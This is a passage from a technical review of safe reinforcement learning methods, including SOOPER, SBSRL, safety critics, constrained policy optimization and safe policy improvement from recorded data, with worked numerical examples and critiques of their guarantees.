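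SOOPER trains its policy in simulated episodes that end wherever the filter would step in. At that point the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would still earn. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the filter if it can do better than the fallback, and otherwise to let the filter step in. The training problem then has no cost constraint, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the policy got no signal that it was triggering the filter, and in two tasks it went on incurring high costs.

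SOOPER gives the agent a bonus for visiting uncertain states while it works on its task, rather than exploring in a separate phase. This allows a guarantee on the reward lost while learning, whereas ActSafe's theorem would permit arbitrarily poor rewards during the first n* episodes. The total lost reward, or regret, over N episodes grows at most like Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ is the maximum information gain. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode tends to zero.

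In five simulated tasks, the fallback policy came from a simulator with altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training in all five, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. The other methods included SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also switches to a backup policy, and two standard methods with no safety guarantee during learning. SOOPER also stayed within budget when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1, although the theory covers only Gaussian noise added to the next state.

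The source of the fallback policy affected learning speed in another test, where a robot had to find a goal half as wide as before. With the old policy as its fallback, SOOPER learned faster than a method whose backup only braked. Braking was safe but gave the agent no information about where to look.

### SBSRL: meeting the budget in every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues argue that penalties and similar substitutes make the agent too cautious. Their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), draws M complete functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts. Each function is one version of how the environment might work. After every episode, the agent clips each function to the latest confidence bounds. For example, if a function predicts a speed of 3 in some state and the bounds now run from 1.8 to 2.2, its prediction there becomes 2.2. The agent may use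 a policy only if

J(π,f̃) ≤ d − Δ

in all M functions, where Δ is a safety margin.

The proof requires only one sampled function to be close to the true dynamics. If M is large enough, at least one is probably within a small distance ζ everywhere. The agent does not know which one, so it requires all of them to meet the budget, and Δ accounts for the remaining difference. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every episode is then safe.

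The number of samples can be extremely large. For a state described by m numbers, the condition is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−m(B²/2 + φ))).

B is the limit on the RKHS norm, and φ grows as ζ gets smaller. With B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, the agent needs about 66,000 functions if two numbers describe the state and 1.5 billion if four do. A larger ζ would reduce the number of functions, M, but increase the margin Δ, which is proportional to ζ and to the square of the episode's length. In an episode of 100 steps, with two numbers for the state, costs of at most 1 and noise of 0.1, keeping Δ below 1 requires a sampled function within 0.000007 of the true one. Vignola and colleagues call their limit on M a conservative worst case and use 30 samples in their Gaussian-process experiments.

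SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. The agent maximises reward, but the total standard deviation along its predicted trajectory must reach a minimum. If the most rewarding policy already passes through enough uncertain states, the constraint has no effect. If no safe policy can reach the minimum, the agent has learned what it can at that level of accuracy and stops exploring. The second theorem shows that this happens after finitely many episodes. The final policy is within ε of the best one that the agent could reach from its starting policies by gradual changes, leaving some of the budget unused throughout those changes.

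On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the safety limit at every iteration and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, whether ActSafe used three or five episodes of pure exploration.

This comparison provides good evidence for the exploration constraint but little evidence about the safety check. To make the comparison fair, Vignola and colleagues gave SBSRL the same sampling method as ActSafe. The proof does not cover that method, because it draws a new random prediction at each step instead of following one function through the episode. In a separate test, a version that follows the proof more closely by drawing complete functions in advance also had no violations. Drawing new functions after each episode led to small violations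 in the cart-and-pole task.

### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

The proofs of all three methods use Gaussian processes, which become too slow for large amounts of data. The larger experiments use ensembles instead. An ensemble is several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The agent treats the model as uncertain where their predictions disagree.

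Suppose five networks predict costs of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 12 for a policy, and the budget is 10. An agent that used the average, 8.8, would run the policy, whereas SBSRL would reject it because the last prediction exceeds the budget. But nothing ensures that the true cost lies between 7 and 12. If all five networks were trained only on dry floors, they may make similar predictions for a wet floor and all be wrong. Vignola and colleagues state that the version with neural networks is a heuristic and "does not inherit the GP theorems".

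| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | A set of safe policies | A fallback policy that is safe in every plausible model | A model with a known error limit, and a policy that is safe by a margin in every plausible model |
| What must stay within budget | The policy's cost in the worst plausible model | Cost so far plus the pessimistic cost of the next action and the fallback | The policy's cost in every sampled model |
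| How the agent explores | Separate phase without reward | Bonus for uncertain states | Minimum total uncertainty per episode |
| Guarantee on reward | For the final policy | For the total over all episodes | For the final policy |
| Safety check with neural networks | Cost penalty for disagreement | Cost penalty for disagreement | Cost limit in each of five networks |
| Test on a real machine | None | Race car, five runs | Race car, three runs |

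The experiments show that disagreement between networks is a useful warning. For each of five simulated tasks, Vignola and colleagues trained five starting models on recorded data and ran SBSRL five times from each. SBSRL kept to the budget in all 25 runs of every task and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. The comparison included SOOPER and MBPO. MBPO, a similar method that ignores uncertainty when judging safety, exceeded the budget in some tasks. In the cart-and-pole task, five networks were enough for safety, and larger ensembles left more of the budget unused and earned slightly less reward.

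SOOPER and SBSRL have both learned on the same kind of real, small remote-controlled race car, which receives 60 commands per second. The car has to reach a goal behind tyres. The commands and position measurements arrive with a delay, so SBSRL's model also takes in recent measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all. The severity of hitting a tyre is measured by the car's kinetic energy at impact, so a fast crash counts much more than a light touch.

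SOOPER started from a fallback policy trained in a simulator and ended up earning roughly twice that policy's reward, staying within its cost budget throughout. It also improved safely when the fallback policy was learned from 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving. SBSRL started from the same amount of data, collected by a safe but mediocre policy. Over 75 episodes, it increased the reward while staying within a cost budget of 15. A version that relied on the average of its networks had higher costs.

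These are the strongest results for model-based safe exploration in this group because they come from a real car, whose delays and tyre grip no simulator reproduces exactly. They are still limited evidence for the guarantees. The reported costs are averages over three or five runs, and SBSRL's budget allows light contact with the tyres, so "safe" here means few hard collisions. Yarden As and Andreas Krause co-authored all three methods, so nobody outside their group made these comparisons. Somebody must also return the car to its starting point after each episode. Vignola and colleagues describe such manual resets as difficult in practice and, like Wendl and colleagues, leave learning without resets to future work.

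## Neural-network risk estimates and constrained policy updates

The model-based methods predict the next state and compute the cost from it. When a robot relies on camera images or has many joints, predicting a single number, the risk of an action, may be easier than predicting the full next state. Neural networks can learn to estimate this risk from large amounts of data, but their estimates do not come with an error bound like the one a Gaussian process provides under its assumptions.

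### Learning to predict failure

A safety critic is a learned function Q(s,a) that estimates how likely the agent is to fail later if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It requires only a signal that marks failures, such as a robot lying on the floor. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it by

Q(s,a) = 1 if s is a failure state, and otherwise γ·E[Q(s′,a′)],

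where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's next action. For each recorded step, the program computes the right-hand side with an older copy of the network and adjusts the current network to reduce the squared difference. Each round of training carries the risk of a failure further back to the actions that led to it.

The discount factor γ lowers the critic's estimate for more distant failures, so the estimate is not quite a probability. With γ = 0.7, an action that leads to certain failure in one step gets 0.7, and one that does so in five steps gets 0.17. If the limit is 0.2, the agent is allowed to take the second action. A larger γ gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that too large a value spreads high estimates over so many states that the critic hardly separates safe from unsafe ones.

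In Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL, the agent samples several actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a limit ε, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The critic that estimates risk learns from data collected by policies that already use this filter. Otherwise it might give a safe action a high risk estimate only because an unsafe early policy failed afterwards.

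In SQRL's first phase, the agent learns an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable. In the second, it uses the critic while it learns a harder task. A simulated four-legged robot learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. In the second phase it fell about 5 per cent of the time, while a robot without a critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the failure rate was 1 per cent. The agent walked around the pits with ε = 0.05 and crossed the bridge with ε = 0.2. In a third task, rotating a cube with a robot hand, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but the version without a critic performed the task better. These rates exclude failures in the first phase.

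### Why a critic needs failures

If an agent has never failed, every target in its training data can be zero, and a critic that outputs zero for all actions fits the data perfectly. A safety filter that relies on this critic would allow every action. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, accept that an agent has to fail a few times if it learns only from its own trials and a failure signal.

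Even when the data include some failures, the problem remains for untried actions. If a robot has never tried a sideways jump, a critic's estimate for that jump depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and a single critic gives no standard deviation to indicate how uncertain the estimate is.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the risk limit. Their proof assumes that the critic is exact for every state and action in the first phase's data, and that these data cover everything the agent meets in the second phase, so it gives no guarantee for actions outside the data. They make these assumptions only for the analysis, not the experiments, and leave the critic's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to future work.

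The filter also affects which errors the agent can correct. If the critic underestimates the risk of a harmful action, the agent may take it, and the resulting failure raises the estimate. But the agent avoids harmless actions whose risk the critic overestimates, so it gets no direct evidence that those estimates are wrong.

### Supplying the failures in advance

One approach is to have someone cause failures on purpose, under supervision, before the agent starts. Thananjeyan and colleagues did this by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle from many starting points. In a task where a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling others, they guided the arm to the block and added random movements to make toppling likely. The recordings of these runs did not need to show how to perform the task.

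Recovery RL uses the critic to switch between two policies. The task policy pursues reward and proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for that action exceeds the limit, a recovery policy acts instead and tries to reduce the estimated risk. SOOPER has a similar fallback rule but starts with a fallback policy that is already safe, whereas a Recovery RL agent has to learn how to recover.

Switching to the recovery policy can make it harder for the task policy to learn. Suppose the task policy proposes a left turn, but the recovery policy turns right. If the agent records only the right turn and its result, the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes a left turn and may keep doing so. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the result under the proposed action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task.

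Performance on the block task was much worse without training on the recorded failures. Stopping the critic and recovery policy from learning during the task reduced performance much less. The main tests used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* reports a similar benefit in a simulated driving task, where 1,000 examples labelled by whether the car was inside a trap lowered the failure rate of every method tested.

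Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. It also did about three times as well as the next best method on a real surgical robot, whose arm had to reach a target without touching printed obstacles. All the methods that used a critic got the same recordings, so the comparison fairly tests how to use a critic.

However, the ratio of successes to violations is a poor measure of safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues add 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so an agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 100/10 = 10. An agent with 999 successes and 99 violations also scores 10, even though it committed eleven times as many violations. They also report the counts separately, and these show that Recovery RL was generally among the safest methods, though not always the safest.

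In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was not good enough to avoid the violation. On the block task, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the dynamics did much better than one without a model. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the agent could call a human supervisor when the critic detects danger, which would help only if the warning came early enough.

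Training the critic on recorded failures lets the harm happen where someone can control it, but the recordings do not cover kinds of failure that nobody thought to record. If every recording shows a collision, the critic has no examples of an overheating motor.

### Ensembles and deliberate overestimation

A second reply is to use an ensemble of critics. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested an ensemble of 20, and its failure rate eventually came close to zero, but later than that of their own method. The delay is plausible because all 20 critics are trained only on zeros before the first failure, so they may all predict that everything is safe.

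Their own method, Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), deliberately overestimates risk. It reverses a technique from offline learning that lowers the estimated reward of actions missing from the recorded data. To the usual squared error, CSC adds the term

α·(average Q of recorded actions − average Q of the current policy's actions).

Training minimises the whole expression, so it lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises those for actions that the policy now favours. The weight α sets the strength of this effect. If the critic were a table, one update would give

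new estimate = ordinary target + α·(p/q − 1),

where p is the probability that the policy chooses the action in that state and q is the action's share of the recorded data there. For an action missing from the data, q is zero, and the added term has no upper limit. This is the right direction for untried actions, although in a neural network the change also spreads to other actions.

The formula guarantees an overestimate only on average. Suppose two actions both have a target of 0.1 and α is 0.1. The first action makes up 80 per cent of the data and the second 20 per cent, but the policy now chooses each half the time. The estimates become 0.0625 and 0.25. Their average under the policy is 0.156, which is above 0.1 as intended, but the estimate for the first action is too low. A filter with a limit of 0.08 would allow that action even though its target is above the limit. Because the filter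 checks actions one at a time, overestimating the average does not make it reliable.

The method gives little protection at the start, probably because the first data come from the first policy, so p and q are almost equal and the formula's added term is close to zero.

The experiments fit this explanation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC in five simulated tasks, including driving past traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs. They report up to 50 per cent fewer catastrophic failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. But the agents still failed quite a few times even with the permitted failure probability set to zero. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. The researchers attribute the early failures to errors in a critic that had not yet learned enough.

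The filter used in practice is also weaker than the one in the theory. Its limit is (1 − γ) times the permitted failure probability minus the latest observed failure rate, with the subtraction done first. With γ = 0.99, a permitted probability of 0.03 and no recent failures, the limit is 0.0003. If the observed failure rate exceeds the permitted probability, the limit is negative and no action with a non-negative estimate can pass. The agent therefore samples up to 100 actions and, if none passes, takes the one with the lowest estimate so that it doesn't stop acting altogether.

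These results date from 2020 and come from four runs per task, so they are weak evidence of how often a current system would fail. They are better evidence that most failures happen before the critic has enough examples of failure in its data.

### Moving an action to the nearest permitted one

Filtering by sampling fails if the policy proposes no acceptable action. The safety layer of Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead calculates a correction. It assumes that in any given state, the cost is approximately linear in the action:

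c(s,a) ≈ c₀(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

The vector g(s) contains the sensitivity of the cost to each part of the action. If the policy proposes action u and the limit is C, the layer looks for the closest action that meets the limit:

minimise ½‖a − u‖² subject to c₀ + gᵀa ≤ C.

To solve this, add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which gives ½‖a − u‖² + λ(c₀ + gᵀa − C). The derivative with respect to a is a − u + λg, and setting it to zero gives a = u − λg. If u already meets the limit, λ is zero and the action stays the same. Otherwise the corrected action must lie exactly on the limit, so that c₀ + gᵀ(u − λg) = C. Solving for λ gives

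λ = (c₀ + gᵀu − C)/(gᵀg).

Suppose the policy proposes (1, 0), the cost is 0.2 + 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂, and the limit is 0.5. The proposed action has a cost of 0.7, which is 0.2 over the limit. Since g = (0.5, 0.5), gᵀg = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and λ = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The corrected action is (1, 0) − 0.4 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.8, −0.2), which has a cost of exactly 0.5.

The multiplier also shows how strongly the layer is intervening. Dalal and colleagues made videos of a simulated spaceship in a corridor and coloured the ship red according to the size of the largest multiplier. The ship turned red less often as training went on, because the policy learned to avoid the walls by itself.

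Linearity is a regularity assumption that lets the agent calculate the cost of actions it has never taken. But the correction leaves no margin for error. If the true sensitivity to a₂ is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the corrected action costs 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.54, and the agent breaks the limit. Aiming for a limit of 0.4 would give the action (0.7, −0.3), with a true cost of 0.46. To choose such a margin, a designer needs some idea of how wrong the sensitivities might be, which a neural network that learns them doesn't provide.

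The calculation also covers only the cost of the current action, so the agent can still reach a state where no action is permitted.

*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also moves to the nearest permitted action, but uses a rule supplied in advance to determine which actions are permitted. A second part of the system pursues reward without any constraint. With the rule, the agent avoids relying on unreliable estimates because it does not have to work out whether an untried action is safe. However, this only works where somebody can already write down which actions are safe in every state.

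### Turning the budget into a penalty

The methods so far check individual actions. Constrained policy updates change the policy itself so that its expected total cost J stays within a budget d. Lagrangian methods do this by subtracting a penalty from the expected reward:

expected reward − λ·(J − d).

The agent improves its policy for the current value of λ. The program then raises λ if the cost is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under budget, so nobody has to know the right penalty in advance.

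Suppose a robot chooses a speed v, its expected reward is 20v − v², its expected cost is 2v, and the budget is 10. The fastest permitted speed is therefore 5. For a given λ, the best speed is 10 − λ. If λ starts at zero and each update adds 0.1 times the amount over budget, the results are as follows:

| Updates | λ | Speed | Cost (budget 10) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
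| 1 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 99 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 6.64 | 13.3 | 88.7 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 5.54 | 11.1 | 80.1 |
| Limit | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 |

The method finds the right speed, but the robot is over budget after every update along the way, because λ rises only when the robot exceeds its budget. Larger updates do not solve this. With a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.1, the costs are 20, 4, 13.6 and 7.8, so the robot drops well below the budget and then exceeds it again.

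A high starting penalty can help. If λ starts at 8 and the factor is 0.1, the cost rises from 4 towards 10 without exceeding it, but rewards are low early on. Choosing such a value requires knowledge of the costs the agent is supposed to learn. In the block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that methods with a penalty were fairly sensitive to its size. Across their experiments, the earlier methods often completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL but with many more violations.

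### Small steps in the policy

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and three colleagues published in 2017, checks the budget before each policy update. The agent has data only from its old policy, so it estimates the new policy's cost by

J(new) ≈ J(old) + E[A(s,a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

The advantage A(s,a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s instead of following the old policy. The average advantage is taken over the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visited. If the old policy's expected cost is 8, the budget is 10 and γ is 0.99, this average must be at most 0.02.

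This estimate ignores that new actions lead to new states. CPO therefore also limits how much the policy can change in one update, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, a KL limit of 0.01 lets the average action move by about 0.14 standard deviations, so almost every action the new policy takes resembles one the agent has recently tried.

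This approach handles untried actions differently. The agent relies on its estimates only close to its data. After each update it collects new data and takes another small step, so its policy can still change a lot over many updates. But the limit applies to the average over visited states, so a policy could change by 1.4 standard deviations in 1 per cent of those states and not at all in the others, and still have an average KL divergence of 0.01.

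Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that CPO replaces the cost constraint with a linear approximation. Fan and Li (2019), in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, note that the constraint holds only in expectation. An imperfect update can violate the constraint even on average.

CSC combines the step limit with its overestimating critic, and its main theorem shows how loose guarantees of this kind can be. With high probability, the new policy's failure probability is at most

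χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·m/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the permitted failure probability, ζ the sampling error, Δ the critic's average overestimate and δ the KL limit. The quantity m is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. The experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which makes the last term 1,400·m. Bharadhwaj and colleagues can guarantee only that m is at most 2, so the term could be as large as 2,800. The critic's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so Δ is at most 2 and reduces the bound by at most 200. With these worst-case values, the bound is far above 1 and so doesn't limit the failure probability.

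According to a second theorem, if the permitted failure probability shrinks over time, the total number of failures over T steps is at most a multiple of √(|S||A|T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Failures become rarer, but the limit grows with the number of state-action pairs, as it would for an agent that learned about each pair separately.

In the experiments, CPO's failure rate eventually came close to zero, but CSC's did so much earlier. CPO was at a disadvantage because it is designed for a cost at every step, and the tasks gave a signal only at the moment of failure. In another test, with a penalty for each step inside a trap, CSC still had fewer failures than the other methods.

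### Putting an error bound back

Fan and Li add a Gaussian process to their cost critic, the guard network. The network estimates the remaining cost, and the Gaussian process models how this estimate changes from one step to the next. If the remaining cost keeps decreasing, the system is moving towards safety, much as with a Lyapunov function. They report far fewer falls during training in a simulated walking task.

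Fan and Li's bound is the usual prediction plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, but the Gaussian process takes its readings from the guard network rather than from the environment. The proof treats the network's errors as noise of limited size, and they discard readings that disagree too much with the observed costs. If the network is wrong about a whole region, it can still make similar errors at many neighbouring points, and averaging does not remove them.

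*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) handles reward with deep reinforcement learning and safety with a separate model. Its algorithm, MASE, permits an action only if the action's predicted cost plus an error limit Γ is within the current threshold.

If no action passes, the agent makes an emergency stop and starts a new episode. It receives a penalty for the action that led to the stop, equal to a constant divided by the smallest Γ among the available actions. With a constant of 1, the penalty is 2 when Γ is 0.5 and 10 when Γ is 0.1. The penalty is therefore small when the stop may have been unnecessary. The program recalculates old penalties as the model improves.

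Wachi and colleagues report no violations in a grid world or in Safety Gym, even during training. In the deep learning version, the error limit comes from a Gaussian process, so the method again needs a suitable kernel. It also needs an emergency stop that works in every state. This is realistic for a slow robot arm, which an engineer can stop at almost any moment, but not for a skidding car, which nobody can return to its starting point.

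## Improving a policy from recorded data

A company or hospital that wants a better policy often has years of records from the one it already uses. In offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from such records. Because it takes no actions while learning, it can do no harm until someone deploys the new policy, but it also can't check doubtful estimates.

The usual safety requirement is that, with high probability, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline policy that produced the records. This matters because a bad policy could stay in use for a long time. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, note that many systems run on numerous devices that are slow to update, and that in crop management or clinical tests the outcome of a decision may take years to appear.

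### Reweighting the records

Suppose a baseline policy chooses among four actions in a single situation, and the company has 1,000 records:

| Action | Baseline probability | Times recorded | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 600 | 5 |
| B | 0.25 | 250 | 7 |
| C | 0.10 | 100 | 6 |
| D | 0.05 | 50 | 9 |

The baseline earns 5.8 per round on average. Importance sampling estimates what another policy π would have earned by giving more weight to the actions that π takes more often than the baseline policy π_b:

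estimated value of π = (1/n)·Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π_b(aᵢ|xᵢ)]·rᵢ

The sum covers all n records, and xᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ are the situation, action and reward in record i. If π always takes B, each record of B has a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and all others have zero weight. The estimate is 250 × 4 × 7/1,000 = 7, which matches B's average reward in the records.

The estimate is less reliable for rare actions. If π always takes D, each of D's 50 records has a weight of 20. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is about 1.3, compared with 0.4 for B. In simulations from *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022), the variance grew more than 300-fold when the number of actions rose from 10 to 5,000 and the number of records stayed the same.

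Long tasks are harder still, because the weights of successive steps multiply. If the new policy always takes actions that the baseline takes with probability 0.25, only about one recorded episode in a million matches it for ten steps, and that episode has a weight of about a million. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that safe policy improvement methods based on importance sampling need exponentially more data as the task gets longer.

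More records from the baseline do not help with an action it never took. Suppose the new policy takes B half the time and a fifth action, E, the other half. The records of B have a weight of 2 and contribute 3.5 to the estimate. E has no records and contributes nothing. The estimate is therefore 3.5 whether E is worth 10 or −10, although the policy's true value would be 8.5 in the first case and −1.5 in the second.

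The formula in effect assigns E a reward of zero. If rewards are never negative, as Saito and Joachims assume, the estimate is too low on average, which is at least cautious. If the formula estimates a cost instead, the error is dangerous because it treats a harmful untried action as having zero cost.

### Copying the baseline where records are scarce

An agent could also use the records to build a model of the environment and search for the best policy in that model. In the example it would always take D, relying on only 50 records. Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), restricts this search with a count threshold N. If a state and action appear together in the records fewer than N times, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest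 estimated value among those recorded at least N times.

With N = 80, action D keeps its probability of 0.05. The other three actions have enough records, so the best of them, B, gets their combined probability of 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.95. The new policy should earn 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 9 = 7.1 per round.

Suppose the rewards in the 50 records of D were high by luck and its true value is 1. The new policy then earns 6.7 and the baseline 5.4, so the improvement is still 1.3. The error doesn't affect the comparison because both policies take D equally often. A policy that always took D would earn 1 instead of the estimated 9.

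When actions affect later states, the agent applies the same rule in every state and computes action values under that restriction. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ))·√((2/N)·ln(2|S||A|·2^|S|/δ)) − estimated improvement.

V is the largest possible total reward, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Earlier bounds of this kind required enough records of every state and action, but SPIBB needs enough records only where it changes the policy.

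The bound is still far too loose for practical use. One of Laroche and colleagues' tests used a grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound's first term is about 128, although no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million records per state and action. The experiments, which used thresholds chosen by testing, are therefore the main evidence that the method works at realistic thresholds.

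In the grid test, Laroche and colleagues generated records and trained policies 100,000 times, and measured both the average result and the average of the worst 1 per cent of runs. An agent that simply optimised its model improved on the baseline on average but fairly often learned a disastrous policy, sometimes even with many records. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the records, and the agent chose them when those few outcomes happened to be good. SPIBB matched or beat the baseline in nearly all settings, but fell slightly below it in some where both the threshold and the number of records were small.

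One competing method planned for the worst plausible model. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where recorded data was plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. Caution about uncertain outcomes can therefore make a policy worse than the baseline if nothing keeps the policy close to the baseline.

SPIBB's advantage depended on the quality of the baseline. In randomly generated environments with a very good baseline, it was the only method that remained safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs. With a poor baseline, almost any change was an improvement, and SPIBB was too cautious when there were few records.

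A variant of SPIBB lets the new policy reduce the probability of a rare action but not increase it. If D's estimated value were 4 instead of 9, the variant would drop D and always take B. The variant has no proof of safety, but in the experiments it was usually safer and better than the original. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's tendency to prefer better-than-average actions. The original did slightly better when a random policy collected the records.

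Later work relaxed other parts of the method. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) mixes the baseline with the optimised policy instead of choosing one or the other for each action. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where the baseline's probabilities are unknown and the agent has to estimate them from the records.

### Pooling records from different states

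Under SPIBB's rule, the new policy never takes an action in a state where the baseline never takes it. The action's count there is zero, so the new policy copies the baseline's probability, which is also zero. If the baseline is deterministic, SPIBB returns it unchanged. SPIBB avoids harmful untried actions by ruling out all untried actions, including any that would improve the policy.

Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, relax this rule by dividing the state into features. Each feature's next value depends only on the action and a few current features, so

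P(next state | s,a) = product over all features i of P(next value of i | relevant features, a).

Suppose a heating system serves eight rooms in a row, each either warm or cold, giving 2⁸ = 256 states. If a room's next temperature depends only on the heater setting and the current temperatures of that room and its immediate neighbours, the agent has to distinguish at most eight cases for each room and setting. Each case covers at least 32 states, and the agent can pool the records from all of them.

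Pooling also lets the agent assess a setting in a state where the baseline never used it. For example, the baseline may never have used the highest setting when all eight rooms were cold. But it may have used that setting when rooms 1 to 3 were cold, at other times when rooms 2 to 4 were cold, and so on along the row. The agent can use these records to estimate the probabilities of what happens to each room and multiply them. It is allowed to change the policy in a state only if every relevant case has enough records.

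The proven count threshold for each case can be higher than for a whole state, because errors in several features add up. In this example, with nine heater settings and δ = 0.05, it is about 3.6 times as high. But the records for each case come from at least 32 times as many states, so the agent needs roughly a ninth of the data if all states are equally common. This is consistent with Simão and Spaan's conclusion that the saving can reach a factor of ten.

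They tested the method on a simulated taxi with 500 states. The following results come from 1,000 repetitions with 50 recorded episodes each:

| Method | Average performance | Level that 99% of runs exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.9 | −27.1 |
| SPIBB | −24.4 | −26.5 |
| Factored SPIBB | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Factored model without SPIBB's restriction | 5.6 | −4.7 |

The shared structure helped much more than the caution. With 50 episodes, the unrestricted factored method was better than factored SPIBB even in its bad runs. With only a few episodes, however, the unrestricted method sometimes produced policies worse than the baseline, while factored SPIBB did not.

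In another test, the agent managed eight networked computers, and the baseline always took the second-best action. Only the factored methods improved on the baseline, which is direct evidence that pooling can make untried actions usable.

The proof requires the designer to know which features affect which. If a hidden duct connects rooms 1 and 8, the agent will pool records that don't belong together, and a large count will make the wrong estimate look reliable. In *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, Simão and Spaan (2019) let the agent learn the dependencies from the records. Even with the correct structure, the agent can learn little about an action that the baseline never took in any state, because no record contains its effects.

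### Estimating through action embeddings

Saito and Joachims share information between actions instead of states. Their method uses an embedding e that describes each action, such as the category of a product, and calculates the weights from embeddings:

w(x,e) = p(e|x,π)/p(e|x,π_b)

The numerator is the probability that the new policy takes an action with embedding e, and the denominator is the same probability for the baseline. The estimate is the average of w(xᵢ,eᵢ)·rᵢ over the records.

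Suppose a hospital's baseline gives drug A to 80 per cent of patients and drug B to 20 per cent. The new policy would give B to half the patients and drug C, which the hospital has never used, to the other half. A and C belong to the same class of drugs, and the embedding is the class. The records of A then have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and those of B a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If patients score 6 on average with A and 8 with B, the estimate is

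0.8 × 0.625 × 6 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 8 = 7.

Ordinary importance sampling would ignore C and give 4.

The estimate is unbiased under two conditions. The baseline must have some chance of producing each embedding that the new policy can produce. The embedding must also capture the action's whole effect on the reward, so that two actions with the same embedding in the same situation have the same expected reward. In the example, drugs of the same class must work equally well.

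If C causes a reaction that A does not, and patients given C score only 2, the new policy's true value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, but the estimate is still 7. When an untried action shares its embedding with one tried action, the bias is the probability that the new policy takes the untried action times the difference between the two actions' values, here 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2. More records of A and B would not reduce this error. In Saito and Joachims's general formula, the bias also grows as the new policy departs from the baseline, and shrinks if the embedding nearly identifies the action.

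A more detailed embedding makes the second condition easier to meet, but it makes the first harder to meet and the weights more variable. In simulations with 20-part embeddings, Saito and Joachims got the most accurate estimates when they left out four parts, although this broke the second condition. This trade is reasonable when overestimates and underestimates are equally bad. A hospital would have less reason to accept it, because an omitted part might be the one that distinguishes a harmful drug from a harmless one.

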